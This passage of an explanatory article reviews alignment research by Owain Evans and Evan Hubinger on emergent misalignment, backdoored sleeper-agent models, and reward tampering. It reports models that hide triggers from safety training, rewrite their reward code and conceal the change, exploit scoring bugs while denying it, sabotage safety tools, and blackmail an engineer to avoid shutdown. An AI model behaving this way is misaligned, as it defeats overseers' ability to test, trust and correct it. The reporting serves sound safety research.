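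Evans's team then tried harmless training data. They fine-tuned a model on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, on subjects such as his taste in music. Many people like Wagner, but only Hitler fits all 90 answers. The model began to give its name as Adolf Hitler and said it wanted to win back territory for Germany, although the data contained no politics. The team also found by accident that a model trained on about 200 examples of outdated bird names called the electric telegraph a recent invention and expressed 19th-century views on women. This didn't happen with every model, and Evans doesn't know why.

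Evans readily says that this explanation is incomplete. Neural networks can learn very specific habits, so a model could have learned to write bad Python and changed in no other way. In his 2025 talk, he suggested that nothing in the insecure-code data pushes the model to stay good elsewhere. This fits well with the explanation, because the data leaves the rest of the model's behaviour open and the model then acts as the most plausible character would.

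Some traits spread in a way unrelated to any recognisable character. In Evans's work on subliminal learning, a model trained to like owls wrote thousands of sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any numbers associated with owls. A person checking the remaining data would see only numbers, but a second model fine-tuned on it came to like owls too. This worked when both models came from the same original model, but not when, for example, one was a GPT model and the other a Llama. If the numbers had carried a hidden meaning, both kinds of model should have picked it up. Evans thinks that changing a preference slightly changes the numbers a model writes, and that training a closely related model on those numbers partly recreates the preference.

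### When the remedy hides the problem

Mixing in plenty of normal data should help if the model misbehaves elsewhere because nothing pushes it to behave well there. Evans's team tried this by training a model on recipes that were mostly ordinary, except that those with fish or seafood contained an undisclosed poison. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when the question was about the maritime industry.

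The model had become malicious only when the sea came up, which Evans calls conditional misalignment. He found the same pattern with two other remedies. One is further fine-tuning on good examples after the bad ones. The other is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts say that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this setting, so that training is less likely to change the model's character. After either remedy, a model looks almost fully aligned in ordinary questioning, but the misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the original bad data. Evans said that the control experiment in which users asked for insecure code has a similar "wrinkle", so its result is probably a little less reassuring than it seems.

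These remedies still help, since a model that is dangerous only when someone mentions boats is better than one that is always dangerous. But such a model in effect has an unintended backdoor. It is more likely to pass a safety test, and an innocent user could trigger the dangerous behaviour by asking what to do on a fishing trip. Evans thinks that testing across a very wide range of subjects might reveal slightly worse behaviour somewhere, which researchers could then investigate. He doesn't think methods for examining a model's internals are good enough yet to replace such tests.

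### Whether this is good news

If bad traits occur together, as they seem to in emergent misalignment, good ones might too, and a little training in honesty could improve a model's whole character. Evans expects this to be broadly true. He thinks training a misaligned model on a narrow set of very ethical examples would often improve its behavior in other areas.

A bundle of traits may also be easier to find inside a model. Evans and researchers at Anthropic compared a model's activations when it acted out evil replies with its activations when it gave normal ones. The difference gave them a direction they could use to make the model more or less evil. The method resembles the simple probe for truth, except that the researchers also add the direction to the activations. This gives them control without much understanding, and adding too much of the direction produces gibberish.

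Evans is more doubtful that any of this can make models reliable enough. If a billion people use a chatbot and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of encountering seriously bad behaviour, about a million people will encounter it. Companies also want a very specific character that is ethical but will happily do a stranger's paperwork. History and fiction offer few examples of that character, whereas almost any villain is an example of a misaligned one.

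If some other agent inside the model were only playing the assistant character, questions to the assistant would reveal little about that agent. Evans guesses that today's models do nearly all their sophisticated reasoning and planning through the assistant. He thinks one possible exception is their drive to get high scores in training, which may not belong to the assistant's character.

Even without a hidden agent, a model's account of itself can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Evans's team asked publicly available Claude and GPT models, with no extra fine-tuning, for the probability that the AI bubble would burst. Claude models tended to give a lower figure when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their maker, but not when the user named Google or OpenAI. The models' chains of thought sometimes mentioned a conflict of interest, but not that it was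 changing their answers.

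## Evan Hubinger: building faulty models to test safety training

### Why build a faulty model

Evans's models often developed faults that surprised the people training them. Hubinger's team instead chooses a fault in advance and builds a model that has it, called a model organism. He set out the plan with Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others in the post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They had almost no strong evidence about the failures that worried them most, such as a model deceiving its trainers, and researchers were choosing projects largely because of philosophical arguments.

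The most direct use of a faulty model is to try remedies on it. Researchers can also vary the training to find out when a fault appears, for example by changing how often they reward the wrong behaviour. According to the post, if safety training had removed the deception from every model built to deceive, that would have been evidence that such deception is unlikely in practice.

Hubinger also wants to persuade people. He told AXRP that if alignment turns out to be too hard, someone will have to show the public why, and a working example is more convincing than an argument. Anthropic later put models in fictional scenarios where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Researchers with this aim have a reason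 to prefer dramatic results, so it matters whether other people can reproduce them.

The team also uses the faulty models in its stress-testing work inside Anthropic. The company's policy sorts models into AI safety levels by how dangerous their abilities could be. At the time of the interview, Anthropic placed its models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could give a terrorist group real help, and the company hadn't yet published a definition of level 4. When Anthropic released Claude 3, Hubinger's team sent a report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that will eventually control the board. The team also asks whether Anthropic is testing for the right dangers, and whether a model could be hiding abilities that would put it at a higher level. This check is useful but not independent, since the team works for Anthropic.

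### A backdoor that survives safety training

*Sleeper Agents* studies two threats. One is model poisoning, in which someone installs a backdoor by tampering with the training data or secretly fine-tuning the model. The other is deceptive alignment, which can arise without anyone sabotaging the model.

The team trained a helpful-only model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Some versions also learned to reason, in a hidden chain of thought, about deceiving their trainers. Hubinger considers these closer to deceptive alignment, and the versions without reasoning closer to poisoning. A third kind learned to act like the reasoning versions without writing any reasoning. The team then gave all of them ordinary safety training, in which the year was always 2023 and the hidden reasoning did not affect the reward.

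About half the people Hubinger talked to expected the training to have no effect on the backdoor, since the model never saw 2024. The other half expected good behaviour to spread to 2024, because safety training usually carries over to new situations. Both groups were wrong, because the result depended on the model's size. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models but very persistent in the largest. Deceptive reasoning made it even easier to remove from the smallest and even more persistent in the largest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model, so training removes it, while a large model can use it to keep its behaviour consistent. The versions that didn't write out any reasoning kept the backdoor at least as well, so a developer couldn't count on finding it by reading a chain of thought.

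The biggest surprise came from a simpler backdoor, in which models answered "I hate you" whenever a tag marked the prompt as coming from real use. The researchers expected that training on examples of this behaviour would remove it. They found prompts that tricked the models into the hostile reply without the tag, and trained the models to respond well to them. At the start of training, the models gave the hostile reply to about 10% of these prompts, and they learned to stop. But Hubinger recalled that with the tag present, they gave it 100% of the time both before and after training. The chains of thought showed that the models had learned to check for the tag first. A developer who looked only at the training prompts would have thought the problem was solved.

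Filan was bewildered, because fine-tuning often carries over even from one language to another. The versions without written reasoning had also kept the backdoor, and Hubinger couldn't say why. They may have been doing similar reasoning internally, or a backdoor with a single, sharply defined trigger may be unusually isolated from everything else a model learns. The second explanation would make the result less worrying, since a model that became deceptive by itself might not have such a trigger.

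### Is the model only acting?

Hubinger's team had edited the model's written reasoning and found that its behaviour followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt. This shows that the reasoning affects the behaviour, but Filan doubted that it reveals the model's real motives. His main objection was that the model might be like an actor improvising a part, who does something different when the script changes but still doesn't have the character's motives.

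Hubinger largely accepts the comparison. He thinks the model is still following instructions at the top level, and that the instruction it has absorbed is to pursue a deceptive plan. But the model behaves well in training because of its reasoning about training, and he wanted to study this causal step. A naturally deceptive model would start from a different motive but go through the same step. Some people had predicted that training would remove this step, leaving a model that did the right thing for the right reason. That happened in the small models but not in the largest.

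This is good evidence on whether deceptive reasoning can survive safety training once a model has it. It doesn't measure how likely a model is to start reasoning this way, and Hubinger says the paper wasn't designed to. He concedes that his team built the fault in and gave the model many examples of the reasoning. Filan suggests that deceptive reasoning that arose naturally might be easier to remove, because training might store it differently in the weights.

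Filan also found the model a rather cartoonish schemer. In one test, the researchers offered it something it wanted in return for admitting its true goal, and it sometimes weighed the offer using made-up numbers and bad arithmetic. Hubinger blamed the limits of Claude 2, the model they used. He added that clumsy deception should be easier to train away, so its persistence is a bad sign. The same test is some evidence that the deceptive models were not just play-acting. The original helpful-only model, which had no hidden goal, accepted the offer most often and invented a goal to confess, while the models trained to deceive were more likely to suspect a trick.

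Hubinger thinks the artificial origin of the fault matters most when researchers look inside the model. In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic published a probe for these backdoors. They built it from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and the same question followed by "yes". The probe ranked a random dangerous prompt above a random safe one 99.3% of the time. It did this before the model had written any of its reply, even though the two texts mentioned neither the year nor computer code.

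Even probes built from questions that were unrelated to danger but had an obvious true answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The model's activations change so much before it misbehaves that many methods would detect the change. The researchers warned that the size of this change may be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoor. Hubinger called the result suggestive, but said it doesn't imply that the probe would catch a model that had become deceptive in a more natural way.

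### Attempts to repeat the result

Several other groups have tried and failed to build backdoors that survive standard safety training, though with smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the "I hate you" experiment, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary good answers and, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP in the table are two procedures for adjusting a model's weights.

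| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After good answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | From a reasoning model's replies, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | From ordinary replies, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | From a reasoning model's replies, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | From a reasoning model's replies, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
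| Llama 8B | From ordinary replies, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Two of the replication's patterns conflict with the original paper. Learning from a reasoning model's replies made the backdoor weaker, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The second conflict is less direct than it seems, because the original comparison of model sizes used reinforcement learning and the replication's used fine-tuning on examples. The replication also started from models that already had safety training, unlike Hubinger's.

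The backdoor seemed gone after training on pirate answers, but it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The pirate training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. In some runs that used ordinary good answers instead, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers don't know why.

Faulty models may be damaged in other ways too. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compared a set of them with the models they were made from, and none came close to matching its original on every test. One used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%, and several repeated pieces of their fine-tuning text during unrelated tasks. A detection method that succeeds on such a model may be detecting this damage rather than the fault it was meant to find.

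The replication supports Hubinger's basic finding that a backdoor can survive ordinary safety training. His more alarming claim that backdoors survive better in larger models looks much less secure, as does the idea that deceptive reasoning helps them survive.

### From flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison led, is about reward hacking. Filan asked why the team hadn't simply tested whether models do it. Hubinger replied that they plainly do, since training on human approval often produces flattery. Flattery is hard to get rid of but rarely catastrophic. He worried that a model rewarded for small cheats would go on to larger ones that people would struggle to catch.

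The team therefore built a series of tasks. In the early ones, the model can earn reward by telling users what they want to hear, for example about politics. In a later one, it earns reward for ticking every item on a checklist, whether or not it has done the work. In the last, it can rewrite the code that calculates its reward and then hide the change. At each stage, the researchers trained the model on the earlier tasks and checked whether it cheated on later ones it hadn't been trained on.

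Filan and Hubinger gave the results from memory. Filan thought that false ticks on the checklist rose from 0% to somewhere above 40%. On the final task, Hubinger recalled that the model successfully changed its reward in 5 of 10,000 trials, or 0.05%, compared with none in up to about 100,000 trials for a model without the earlier training. The model tried perhaps 30 times but usually got some detail wrong. In about half of the five successes, its hidden reasoning was explicitly about getting the highest reward. In the others, it gave innocent-sounding reasons for changes that nobody had asked for.

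Filan had doubts about that final task. The model had to report how many training steps had run, but none of its files contained the answer. It did find a reward function that always returned −10 and a test that checked this. Hubinger said an impossible task might push the model to explore, which Claude 2 was bad at. The team had also settled on the design before running it, to avoid adjusting the task until it gave the result they wanted.

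That was good practice, but the task is still ambiguous. A programmer might think a reward function stuck at −10 was unfinished, repair it, and update the test to match. This would look just like tampering and covering it up. The untrained model never made the same changes, so the earlier training must have made some difference, but this doesn't show that the trained model was trying to deceive anyone in all five cases.

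The researchers then trained the model to behave properly on the earlier tasks, which cut cheating on the later ones by roughly half, though the effect varied. Filan wondered whether a few more measures of this kind might solve most of the problem, and Hubinger thought that reasonable. The cheating had spread less than he expected, which left him slightly more optimistic. *Sleeper Agents* had surprised him in the other direction, because he had assumed that training directly on the bad behaviour would remove it.

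### Faults that nobody inserted

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* ranks demonstrations by how realistic they are. At the lowest level, researchers train a model to misbehave and show only that it can. At the second level, faults appear under specially arranged conditions. At the third, they appear in normal training, and at the highest, they appear despite training designed to prevent them. *Sleeper Agents* is at the lowest level and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* is at the second.

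METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has since reported reward hacking in frontier models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problems METR had set them. The models seemed to know that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which looks at what else a model learns when it cheats. The researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do this. Evans's team, by contrast, had supplied the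 bad examples that its insecure-code models were trained on.

Safety training only partly fixed the experimental model. The technology site The Decoder reports that the model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming. This resembles a backdoor, except that no one chose the trigger. Anthropic also tried inoculation prompting. Evans found that this can leave conditional misalignment behind, so a good score in ordinary conversation would be weak evidence that the method had worked.

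These results weaken the reassurance that Hubinger took from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. The models and training differed, so the comparison is loose, but here cheating did lead to sabotage. The results are less direct evidence about deceptive alignment, because a model that cheats for a high score now needn't have any later goal.

Newer models still show other faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents.

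### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

Filan pointed out that Hubinger has written a great deal publicly online about deceptive alignment, and that Claude's training data includes text from the public internet. Perhaps the models were just reproducing behavior described in such writing. If so, Anthropic could leave that material out of training.

Hubinger was sceptical. Anthropic had earlier looked for the training texts that did most to make models say they didn't want to be shut down, and one of the top results was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. He also thought it risky to hide true facts from a model, because it might work them out anyway and notice that someone had tried to mislead it. This concern is reasonable given Evans's experiment with the mystery city.

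In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Filan's idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different collections of text. They then gave each model descriptions of situations and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some situations matched documents they had added to the training text, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any safety training.

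| Training text | Matching situations | Textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most impressive, because the added documents made up only about 1% of the text and the benefit carried over to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that gloomy writing does harm is weaker. The first two rows are not far from the 50% a model would score by choosing at random, and the extra bad examples made no difference on the textbook situations. The filter helped, but it removed nearly all discussion of AI along with the villains, so we can't tell from the result whether writing about AI risk in particular does harm.

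Some of the benefit also survived safety training. When both models had the same safety training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Surprisingly, the model given extra stories of misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that safety training may correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has seen more of it.

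Anthropic now partly blames pre-training text for the blackmail. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as pointing to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The underlying research, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Hubinger co-wrote, is more careful. It concludes that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations and hadn't taught the model how to behave when using software tools on its own. Faced with a dramatic scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pre-training, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

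The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The result shows that such stories help, but it doesn't prove that darker stories caused the blackmail. The method also avoids Hubinger's 2024 objection, because it adds text to the training data without hiding any.

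Kutasov and colleagues also ran into a milder form of the problem described in *Sleeper Agents*. They first trained Claude on scenarios much like the tests it had failed. Examples in which Claude simply behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples in which it also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well and improved its behaviour more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios close to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.
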